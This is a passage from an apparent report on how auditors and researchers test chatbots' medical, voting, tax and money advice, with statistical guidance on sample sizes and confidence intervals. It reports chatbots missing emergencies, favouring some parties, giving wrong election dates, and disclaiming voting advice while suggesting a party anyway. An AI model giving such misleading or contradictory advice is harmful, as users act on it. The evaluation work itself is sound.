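In free-text answers, the models typically told the asthma patient to be seen the same day, within hours. They told the ketoacidosis patient who had no laboratory results to check blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. Two of the six models also marked the free-text answers, and often placed this advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category because the scale has no level for "today". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought some of this advice was safe and appropriate, and did not accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

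This is a good reason to distrust any single rate of missed emergencies, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health catches emergencies reliably. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on their own because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. When the original study gave ChatGPT Health the same versions of the same four emergency descriptions, it missed one. The other misses in that study came from versions that Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test, some of which included the remark by a friend or relative.

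The original study's findings about suicide are also harder to dispute, because they depend on whether a banner appeared, not on how urgent a case was judged to be. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a crisis line. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of a description of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, but for none when the researchers added normal blood-test results. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. The banner is part of the product rather than the model, so a test through a programming interface would not have found the fault.

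There is no known published retest of a later version of ChatGPT Health. The January test ran two days after the launch, on a smaller OpenAI model that the company may have since replaced. Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their messages and the responses to them, so anyone with access to the product could repeat the test and see whether the banner now works.

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with an existing alternative, the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. For one of these cases, a sudden form of glaucoma, the symptom checker offered a call with a nurse. Five emergencies are too few to rank the services.

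### When is a chatbot a medical device?

No health agency ran any of these tests. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration regulate medical devices, which can include software. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Software meant to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a device, while software that provides general health information may not be. Gizmodo reports that Marty Makary, as head of the FDA, said in early 2026 that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation.

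A definition based on intended use gives companies a reason to be careful about how they describe their products. KFF Health News found some 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store, where "therapy" was often a marketing term and the small print said that the app could not diagnose or treat disease. The privacy policy of OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, for example, says that the app does not provide treatment. OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as able to recommend how urgently someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of their disclaimers and may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do.

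Wysa offers a consumer app and also holds an FDA "breakthrough device" designation for its work with adults who have chronic pain and depression. The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval, and it offers no assurance about a 13-year-old using the consumer app.

Device regulators usually judge a product on evidence that its maker submits, so a company that never applies may never have to show them how its chatbot behaves. The FCA's perimeter leaves a similar gap. Mystery shoppers could test an app's disclaimer that it does not diagnose by describing symptoms to it and counting how often it names an illness and recommends a treatment.

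### Pretending to be a child in crisis

Simulated tests avoid exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice. Trials with real users can show what people do with the advice, but it would be unethical to give suicidal teenagers a chatbot that may be unsafe just to find out whether it fails. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not need approval from an ethics board because their patients were invented and no human took part.

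That reasoning does not hold when human staff work alongside the chatbot. The Common Sense Media tests of Alongside and Sonar led staff to telephone guardians and schools and, in the most serious case, to begin the reports that American law requires when a child may be in danger. Sonar's coaches were also writing to the supposed child. A false emergency can distress these workers and take their time from a pupil who needs it. If Sonar cannot reach the emergency contacts, it notifies the local authorities, so a careless test could send them looking for a child who does not exist.

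Testers can reduce the risk and still keep the test a surprise. They could arrange it with a senior manager without telling front-line staff, or supply an emergency number that a colleague will answer at once. They should agree beforehand when to reveal the test, and stop before anyone calls the police. A manager who knows about the test might warn the staff, so testers should disclose in the published result that the company knew.

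Testers need protection too. Playing a suicidal patient for 200 messages, or a child receiving sexual messages, could be distressing even for someone who knows they are talking to a machine. Once a chatbot flirts with a tester posing as a 13-year-old, the tester has little to gain by continuing, and in some countries a sexual text about a child may be illegal however it was produced.

Other testers need the exact messages to repeat a test, but publishing phrases that get past a chatbot's safeguards could help someone obtain harmful advice. Watchdogs could publish the ordinary messages and the marking rules in full, and give the most dangerous exchanges only to the company, the regulator and researchers who agree to keep them private.

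## How have watchdogs tested chatbots that advise voters?

After testing companion apps, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) tested chatbots as voting advisers. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, it warned people not to ask a chatbot which party to vote for. In more than half of its test cases, the chatbots had put one of the same two parties first. American organisations have mostly tested chatbots on questions about when and how to vote, which have correct answers set by law.

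### 1,500 invented Dutch voters

Most Dutch voters did not plan to ask a chatbot for voting advice, but many young people were open to it. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, and another 19% said they might. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 6% and 10%.

Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) wrote 1,500 tester profiles with opinions taken from political parties' positions. It gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French company Mistral's chatbot, and asked each chatbot for the three parties that best matched each profile. It then compared the answers with those from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting guides. Users of these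 guides respond to a series of political statements and are shown which parties hold the closest views.

The chatbots most often ranked first the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), one or the other came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one of the chatbots. The PVV had about 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Voters on the right tended to get the PVV and voters on the left GroenLinks-PvdA, so the chatbots made Dutch politics look more polarised than it is.

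Four parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly: the Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the conservative Protestant SGP and DENK, which draws much of its support from voters with a migrant background. The CDA went on to win 18 of the 150 seats in parliament, so the chatbots rarely gave first place to a party that many people wanted to vote for.

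If each chatbot handled the same number of cases, the other three put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first about 48% of the time on average. The gap between 48% and 80% suggests that the fault varies a good deal by product. The AP attributes it to the way AI chatbots work, relying on training data that nobody can check and on web pages that may be wrong or outdated. That may be right, but testing the chatbots' answers can't establish the cause.

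Another possible cause is that the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had won the most seats in the 2023 election, so the chatbots' training data probably contained more about them than about the SGP. Testers could check this by giving a chatbot every party's programme along with the voter profile. If the chatbot then recommended the CDA for profiles of CDA voters, its main problem would be a lack of information about the smaller parties, which a company could fix.

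### An answer key where no answer is true

No expert can say which party a person ought to vote for, so testers cannot mark the reply to "Who should I vote for?" as they would mark a reply about a tax deadline. The AP solved this by inventing voters whose best match was already known. A tester takes one party's positions on, say, housing, immigration and farming, and describes a voter who holds all of them, without naming the party. Which party holds those positions is a matter of fact, so a chatbot that names a different party as the best match has made a mistake.

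The AP's finding about the CDA, BBB, SGP and DENK depends on this kind of answer key, but the 56% figure counts every time two parties came first, even if they were the right match. Whether 56% is too high depends on how many of the invented voters held those parties' views. If the AP had divided its profiles equally among the 15 parties that won seats in 2023, the two parties should have come first about 13% of the time. If it had divided them according to the 2025 election result, in which the two parties won 46 of the 150 seats, the figure would be 31%. So 56% is far too high for any reasonable mix of profiles. A clearer headline figure would have been the share of profiles for which each chatbot put the right party first, or at least among its three suggestions.

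The voting guides matter more when a voter agrees partly with several parties, as most people do. The best match then depends on how the guide calculates it. Suppose a voter and two parties each rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Statement 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Statement 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
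| Exact agreements with the voter | | 2 | 0 |
| Total distance from the voter | | 4 | 3 |

A guide that counts exact agreements would recommend Party A, while one that adds up the distances would recommend Party B, and neither would be wrong. The choice of statements matters too, because a guide with five questions about farming and one about housing will sort voters differently from a guide with the reverse. So a chatbot that disagrees with StemWijzer about a voter with mixed views has not necessarily made a mistake.

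A voter who shares all of a party's positions agrees with it on every statement and is at zero distance from it. Both methods give the same answer for that voter, so the choice of method doesn't excuse the chatbots' errors on exact matches. The AP's best evidence is therefore that the chatbots almost never ranked four of the parties first, because this finding doesn't depend on accepting the guides as a standard.

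The AP also argues that the chatbots give voting advice, whereas the guides only show where the parties stand and which ones fit the user's preferences. This distinction is weak, since someone who sees a party at the top of StemWijzer's results may well take it as advice. The better argument for the guides is that they interpret the parties' positions openly. A party that thinks a guide has misrepresented it can point to the statement and object, which it cannot do with a chatbot.

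### Would real voters ask like this?

Few people would give a chatbot a complete list of their political opinions. They might mention rent and immigration, say they distrust one of the party leaders, and ask which of the other parties to vote for. The AP reports that the same two parties came up regardless of the user's question or instruction, so its result probably doesn't depend on the exact wording. Testing with a full profile also makes the task easier than it would be in real life. A chatbot that fails to suggest the CDA when given all of the party's positions is unlikely to suggest it when given only one or two.

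The AP's test cannot show how many real voters would get bad advice, because most voters don't match one party exactly and the AP chose the mix of profiles. Some voters also want something other than the closest match. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Americans have used chatbots to choose candidates, and that some requests to Claude involved strategic voting. A Dutch voter might likewise prefer a large party that could keep a rival out of government. An answer key based on opinions would mark a good strategic suggestion as wrong, so testers would need to state in the profile that the voter wants the closest match.

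A chatbot's answers may also depend on information it already has about the user. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are studying this, but Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Testers cannot measure the effect of months of earlier chats by pasting user profiles into new conversations.

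Data from one company suggest that voters do not usually ask chatbots whom to choose. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the American midterm elections of November 2026 wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. These contests are harder to test, because a candidate for judge may have published no positions from which to build a profile. Voters in them also have few other sources to compare with the chatbot's answer.

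The AP asked companies to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also said that AI systems that give such advice should meet the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency. If chatbots refused, Dutch voters would lose little because they have two good guides to turn to, but voters in an American county where nobody has compared the candidates would lose more. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* points out that Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. Testers should record the suggestion as well as the disclaimer, because the voter reads both.

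### The Danish check

Researchers in Denmark ran a similar test. They built fictitious voters from real parliamentary candidates' answers to a newspaper's election questionnaire, then asked several language models to recommend parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* reports that the recommendations again heavily favoured some parties. The models suggested the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often, and some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

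Invented voters based on candidates' answers are more realistic than those based on party programmes, because each has a combination of opinions that a real person holds. But treating the candidate's own party as the correct answer is less reliable, because a candidate can disagree with their party on several points. If a model suggests another party, its answer may reflect those disagreements.

The Danish results support the AP's finding that chatbots favour some parties, but not its finding that they push voters towards two opposite poles, because the chatbots also favoured the Moderates, a centrist party. The researchers also had the models answer the political questionnaires themselves. All of them landed at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Yet they recommended the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often, so a chatbot's own answers are a poor guide to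 the advice it gives. The models had no special background information about Danish politics, so a chatbot that searches the web might do better.

### Election rules in the United States

Questions about how to vote are easier to mark. For example, a chatbot is wrong if it gives any date other than 3 November for Election Day in 2026. Dewey Digital, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, ran the largest American test. It put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and state governor.

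The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people often type into the search box, and kept the exact phrasing, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. This is a good way to avoid questions that only experts would ask. But people tend to write more to a chatbot than to a search engine, and the extra details can determine the answer. For example, whether someone can still register may depend on when they moved house, which a search phrase would probably leave out.

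In a sample of October's answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If the sample had equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%.

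A separate test in September produced a similar overall figure. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found that 6% of replies to general questions in English were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. ISD concluded that 12% of replies could meaningfully mislead voters. This figure is more fairly compared with the nonprofit's 13.9% than with its 5.9%, because ISD counted every inaccurate or outdated reply. ISD also rated 16% of replies incomplete or unclear, and found two from the model Muse Spark that gave Election Day as 4 November.

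States United, an American group that works on election rules, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in August. Its *AI and Elections* also found incomplete answers, as well as inconsistent ones, although the accuracy of AI platforms had been improving.

The chatbots failed to answer more often in Spanish than in English. From September, the nonprofit's researchers asked four of their questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For questions about voting, 32% of the Spanish replies were a refusal, an error message or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An accuracy score that covers only the answers given would not reflect these failures. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

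### When the sources are wrong

The same project showed that chatbots can mislead voters while reporting their sources correctly. On 20 October 2026 the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) searched the answers collected since July and found 869 that quoted the firm's figures, in 15 of the 63 races. Copilot quoted them 298 times, ChatGPT 258 and Claude 147, but Gemini only 13. In the Georgia races, none of the answers the researchers reviewed questioned the pollster.

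The chatbots had mostly taken the numbers from websites that collect polls. The New York Times had also included them in its collection, so a careful human adviser could have made the same mistake. A tester who checked the answers against the leading poll trackers in September would have marked them correct. Errors in the sources carry over into the answer key, but testers who keep the full replies can mark them again when a source turns out to be false.

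### Did the developer interface misrepresent Claude?

Claude got one answer in three wrong, which led to a dispute about the test's method, the American public broadcaster NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface that ordinary users see.

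A developer interface lets programmers send questions to a model from their own software, which is practical for a test that collected almost 1,800 answers a day. But a model reached this way may lack the instructions and tools of the chatbot the public uses, so the part of the test that used this interface was not strictly a mystery-shopper test.

Web search is the part most likely to affect accuracy. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to find current information about a race online. A model without search would give many outdated answers through no fault of the product. A lack of search does not seem to be the whole explanation here. Wedgewood published its first poll in June 2026, and Claude quoted the firm's numbers 147 times, which it could hardly have done without searching. But those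 answers were about candidates, and some may have come from the web interface, so they do not prove that Claude searched before every answer about voting rules.

Anthropic's objection concerned safeguards, which it says pointed people to reliable sources during the midterms. A link to an official election site could stop a voter from acting on a wrong deadline, but the deadline in the answer would still be wrong. If the test lacked such safeguards, Claude's answers would look more dangerous than they were in practice, but this would not explain why so many were inaccurate. Other safeguards, such as hidden instructions to check official pages first, could have improved the answers themselves.

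The nonprofit's reply addresses the objection directly, because it concerns the product that voters use. Its strength depends on how many questions the researchers repeated and whether they asked them in the same week. The best check would be to send each question through both interfaces on the same day and have someone mark the answers without knowing which interface produced them. Excluding Claude's result would lower the overall error rate only from about 14% to 11%, assuming equal numbers of answers from each product. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

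Journalists had the same argument with Meta in 2024. For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert raters assessed answers from five models accessed through developer interfaces, and a majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer from Meta's Llama 2, for example, was that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public used a different product. Proof News accepted that the web versions might behave differently.

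Meta's objection was a good reason not to present the score as its own chatbot's. But "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies and public bodies build products, such as GOV.UK Chat, on these interfaces. A voter who uses such a product gets whatever safeguards its builder has added, and may get none of those in the model maker's own chatbot.

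## How much can a test of this size show?

The Canadian auditors asked the tax agency's chatbot six questions, while researchers checking election answers in the United States collected more than 150,000 replies. More questions generally make a score more precise. A reader also needs to know how the testers chose their questions, what they accepted as a right answer and which version of the product they used, because each of these can change the score greatly.

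### How testers choose the questions

Testers who draw questions at random from a helpline's real enquiries can estimate how often a chatbot would mislead the helpline's callers. The questions also keep the callers' vague wording and missing facts. But most of the sample will be common enquiries, so it may not include a rare question where a wrong answer would be expensive. Outside testers also seldom have access to an operator's records.

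For its 2026 money test, Which? instead took its questions from popular searches, its journalist Josh Wilson told Rowe. Anyone can find questions this way, and the answers matter to many people. But many websites already answer popular questions, so chatbots may do better on them than on a typical enquiry.

Known trap questions, such as the one that assumes a £25,000 ISA allowance, make a test harder. They made up a tenth of the questions in the 2025 test that Laughlin describes. They are worth including, but testers should score them separately, because otherwise the total score depends on how many of them the test includes.

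Google told Which? that 15 queries were not a representative sample. This objection confuses sample size with representativeness. Fifteen questions picked at random from real enquiries would be representative, but the resulting score would be imprecise. The score would be precise if a tax lawyer wrote ten thousand questions, though they might not be questions that ordinary customers ask.

### What counts as a right answer

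Testers should write the answer key before they see any replies, with a source and date for each answer and a list of the omissions that matter. When GAO stopped accepting partial answers from the IRS helpline, the helpline's accuracy score fell from 83% to 63%. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports a 57% failure rate for 18 models on money questions. Begeek's *Conseils financiers : les IA affichent de sérieuses limites* (2026) explains that this rate includes incomplete answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not show how often the models gave false information.

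A detailed marking scheme can still leave a lot to judgement. In NerdWallet's scheme for the tax test, chatbots could earn up to five points for advice that resembled "NerdWallet house views". Those points measure agreement with the tester, which may not be the same as good advice. The scheme also gives two different scores, two points and one point, for three wrong answers on the quiz questions. Readers can spot these problems only because NerdWallet published the scheme.

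Markers disagree too, and the raw rate of agreement can overstate how consistently they mark. If two markers each pass 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these two markers agreed on 90% of answers, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is only moderate.

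In its 2026 test, Which? had one expert per subject mark every tool's answers to the same questions. This makes comparisons between tools safer than comparisons between subjects. A strict pensions expert would not favour Gemini over ChatGPT, but low marks for pensions might reflect that strictness rather than poor answers.

### Version, account and date

NerdWallet tested the default version of each chatbot because that is what a typical user sees. This is the right choice for a consumer warning, but the scores may not apply to people who pay. In Saturn's test, the failure rate was 14 points higher for free models than for paid ones, which is more than the gap between first and last place in the 2026 Which? ranking.

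An account's history can also change the answers. NerdWallet's testers began each chat by telling the chatbot to forget all previous ones, but it still used biographical details from earlier questions. It also seems to have used the apparent location of their internet connection when it told them where to file taxes. Wilson avoided some of this by reinstalling the browser before each question.

Clean accounts make a comparison fair, but most regular users' accounts have a history. A chatbot that has stored a user's job or address from last year may make errors that would not appear on a clean account. Testers could set up a few accounts with a scripted history and ask the same questions from both kinds of account.

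Both the chatbot and the law can change, so a full record of a test would include the date and time of each answer, the model name shown on screen, whether search was on, and when the answer key was last checked.

### Two out of six against five out of six

Charlie, the Canadian tax chatbot, got two of the auditors' six questions right, and public AI tools got five. With six other questions of the same kind, the scores might have been quite different. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much they could vary. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many tests, would capture the true accuracy 95% of the time.

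The textbook formula for a 95% range is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For Charlie this gives a range from −4% to 71%, although accuracy cannot be negative. If Charlie had got all six questions right, the range would have had no width, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They used simulated tests whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% ranges included the true figure only 92.5% of the time.

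They recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval, which works much better for small samples. With z = 1.96, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie, right answers: 2 of 6 | 33% | 10% to 70% |
| Public AI tools, right answers: 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| Canadian tax agents, recorded general questions on individual tax: probably 4 of 8 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
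| IRS chatbot's search box, failures: 44 of 53 | 83% | 71% to 91% |

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada published only percentages for the tax agents, so the number of calls is inferred. It rated 50% of the calls with general questions accurate and 38% complete, which would fit four and three of eight calls. The percentages for account questions fit 43 calls, and the two groups add up to the 51 recordings in the sample. With only eight calls, the agents' true accuracy on general questions could have been anywhere from poor to fairly good.

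The overlap between the intervals for Charlie and the public tools does not by itself settle whether the public tools were better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, of a gap at least this unusual if both were equally accurate. Here the p-value is about 0.24, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples. In their Bayesian method, a tester first treats every level of accuracy as equally likely for each product, then updates on the results. This gives a probability of about 95% that the public tools were more accurate. The figure depends on that starting assumption, and neither calculation accounts for the auditors choosing the questions themselves. Still, the public tools were probably better than Charlie on questions like these, by an unknown amount.

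The auditors put the same six questions to both products, so a paired test would suit the data better than Fisher's. A paired test uses only the questions that one product got right and the other got wrong. The auditors did not publish results for each question, but only two splits are possible. If Charlie also missed the one question that the public tools got wrong, the tools did better on three questions and Charlie on none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. If Charlie got that question right, the tools did better on four and Charlie on one, which gives 0.375. With six questions, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if one product gets every question right and the other gets every question wrong.

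### How many questions would separate 64% from 71%?

In the 2025 Which? test, ChatGPT scored 64% and Perplexity 71%. These are averages of expert grades, but suppose they were shares of right answers, and that testers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there were none. The number of independent questions for each tool would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.71 × 0.29) / (0.71 − 0.64)² ≈ 700

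With 40 questions per tool, testers would have about a 10% chance of detecting the gap. They could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 30 points or more.

A test that uses graded marks can need fewer questions than one that marks answers right or wrong, because graded marks usually vary less. If the marks for individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 130 questions per tool would be enough. Which? has not published the spread of its marks, so outsiders cannot tell whether 20 points is realistic.

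Testers also need fewer questions if they put the same ones to every tool, as Which? did, and compare the results question by question. A question that is hard for one chatbot tends to be hard for the others, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method wherever possible. If the two tools' results had a correlation of 0.5, testers would need about 350 questions instead of the 700.

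### Asking again and asking something else

A chatbot's score varies for two reasons: the testers might have chosen other questions, and the chatbot might have given other answers to the same ones. Miller, who works at Anthropic, separates the two:

Variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between answers to one question / K) / n

K is the number of times the testers ask each question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part, so the first part limits precision however large K is.

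In one of Miller's worked examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. If testers ask each question once, the smallest gap they can reliably detect between the models is about 13 points. Asking each question ten times lowers that to about 7.5 points, and unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6. If the testers instead asked each model 1,980 different questions, which takes the same number of messages as the ten repeats, they could detect a gap of 4.2 points.

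The same problem arises when testers ask several versions of one question. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it with school mathematics exercises made from templates by changing only details such as names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score between draws was 2.7 points when 100 exercises came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates, with ten exercises from each.

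Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for these exercises. With ten versions of each exercise, the design effect is 7.7, so a set of 100 carries about as much information as 13 unrelated exercises. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04, so the loss depends heavily on the material. Ten questions about one tax allowance may well resemble the mathematics exercises more than the programming tasks.

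The precision of a chatbot test depends more on how many different questions it asks than on how many answers it collects. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions up to five times each, producing nearly 11,000 answers, but the precision of each model's score depends mainly on the 121 questions. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses. A Wilson interval for that miss rate would run from 40% to 63%, but the responses came from only four patient descriptions, so the uncertainty about emergencies in general is much greater.

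Asking a chatbot the same question several times is the right way to measure its consistency, which matters to customers in itself. When three NerdWallet testers asked for tax software using the same prompt and tester profile, one chatbot put FreeTaxUSA first for one tester and TurboTax first for another. Repeating questions also helps to catch occasional errors. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks it five times has a 67% chance of seeing the error.

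### What can a small test establish?

One saved conversation is enough to prove that a product can give a particular answer. In Saturn's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained a pension tax rule wrongly, and a user who acted on that explanation could have faced a £17,500 tax charge. Another answer included a made-up rule that people can stop repaying a student loan by moving abroad. Both examples come from 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. A company can fix such an error without knowing how common it is.

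An error that turns up in a small test is also unlikely to be extremely rare. If a kind of error occurred once in 10,000 answers, a tester who asked 40 questions would have only a 0.4% chance of seeing it. This reasoning does not apply to traps, because the testers chose them to provoke errors.

Small tests can also show that a fault is severe. The American inspector general tried only 53 terms in the IRS chatbot's search box, but even the lower end of the interval for the failure rate is 71%. If the terms resembled what taxpayers type, the sample was large enough to show that the search box failed most of the time.

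It takes many questions to show that a chatbot is safe. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For n above about 30, this chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 40 questions without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions without a failure.

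ChatGPT Health gave 128 responses to four textbook emergencies and missed none of them. For those four emergencies, in the wordings tested, the rule of three gives a maximum failure rate of about 2.3%. For textbook emergencies in general, the sample is only four cases, so the exact calculation allows a failure rate of up to 53%.

### Why headline rates differ so much

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
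|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, harder questions | Money questions with several steps of calculation | Wrong or incomplete | 88% |
| Saturn, all questions | 121 money questions | Wrong or incomplete | 57% |
| Canadian auditors, public AI tools | Six tax questions | Inaccurate | 17% |
| American election test, October 2026 | Common questions about how to vote | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

The 88% figure comes from Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), which also reports that some models failed on 99% of the harder questions. These rates do not show that chatbots are four times worse at financial questions than at voting questions, because a polling date is a single fact stated on an official page, while a pension calculation can go wrong at any step. Saturn also counted incomplete answers as failures.

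The mix of questions can change the overall failure rate even when the chatbots and the marking stay the same. Suppose the models failed on 88% of hard questions and 40% of the rest. They would fail about 45% of a test in which one question in ten was hard, and 64% of a test in which half were. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing a separate rate for each level of difficulty, with the number of questions in each.

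The 57% average failure rate in Saturn's test also includes older and weaker models, so it doesn't show how well the best ones perform. The best performer, Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of the time, which is a more useful figure for a customer choosing a chatbot.

### Who gains from a bad score?

Many of the organisations that test chatbots also sell something that competes with them. Saturn sells AI to financial advice firms, and readers must give their name, email address and company to download its full report. The report also considers whether a shift away from "excessive regulation" would make advice available to more people sooner, so Saturn is also making a case about the law. Which? presents its 2026 results on a page that offers expert money guidance for £49 a year. NerdWallet earns money from advertising partners whose products it features, and one of its test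 questions asked for a tax software recommendation. NerdWallet states that the advertising does not influence its evaluations.

A tester with a commercial interest may still get the right result, but that interest can affect which questions it chooses, how strictly it marks and which number it puts in the headline. The interest is much less likely to affect a saved conversation in which a chatbot gives last year's tax rate. Readers can therefore trust such a tester's examples more than its percentages, unless it publishes the questions, the answer key and all the replies.

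AI companies have an interest in showing that their chatbots do well. When OpenAI cited its own tests to counter the 2026 Which? results, it gave no scores. Public auditors have no product to sell, which is a good reason for them to run their own tests.

### A worked design with 200 questions

Suppose a public auditor wants to know how often a tax agency's generative chatbot misleads people, and whether a free general-purpose chatbot would do better. The auditor could ask both chatbots the same 200 questions.

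Of the 200 questions, 160 would be a random sample of the agency's real enquiries from the past year, with personal details removed. Each subject's share of the sample would match its share of enquiries, and no two questions would depend on the same rule, so that each adds new information. The other 40 would be trap questions, which contain a false assumption, concern a recently changed rule or leave out an essential fact. The auditor would report the trap results separately and base the headline score only on the random sample. Choosing all 200 questions at random would reduce the margin of error by less than one percentage point, so the traps are worth including.

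Two tax specialists would agree the answer key in advance, with a source for every answer and a list of the conditions that a complete answer must mention. Each question would also have a short tester profile. As in NerdWallet's test, the tester would reveal the facts in the profile only if the chatbot asked for them.

Testers would put each question to both products on the same day, in a new conversation on a clean account with default settings, and finish within a week. They would then ask a random 40 of the 160 questions four more times on different days to measure consistency. That makes 720 conversations: 400 first answers and 320 repeats.

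Two markers would grade each first answer as right, incomplete, wrong or refused, without knowing which product it came from. They would separately mark any answer that could cause serious loss. A third person would settle disagreements, and the auditor would publish the two markers' kappa, a measure of how far they agreed beyond chance.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and cleaning the questions | 200 at 15 minutes | 50 |
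| Writing and checking the answer key | 200 at 90 minutes | 300 |
| Asking the questions | 720 conversations at 5 minutes | 60 |
| Marking first answers twice | 800 markings at 10 minutes | 133 |
| Marking repeats once | 320 markings at 10 minutes | 53 |
| Settling disagreements | 60 at 20 minutes | 20 |
| Analysis, companies' replies and writing | | 120 |
| Total | | 736 |

At £60 an hour, this would cost about £44,000. The times are guesses, and the marking time is the easiest to get wrong. The Canada Revenue Agency spends about an hour evaluating each telephone call, including listening time, but a written answer is quicker to check. The answer key is the largest cost, and specialist work can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or about $3,900 each. Even so, the whole audit would take less than 1% of the 130,000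 hours the Canadian agency spent evaluating calls in a year.

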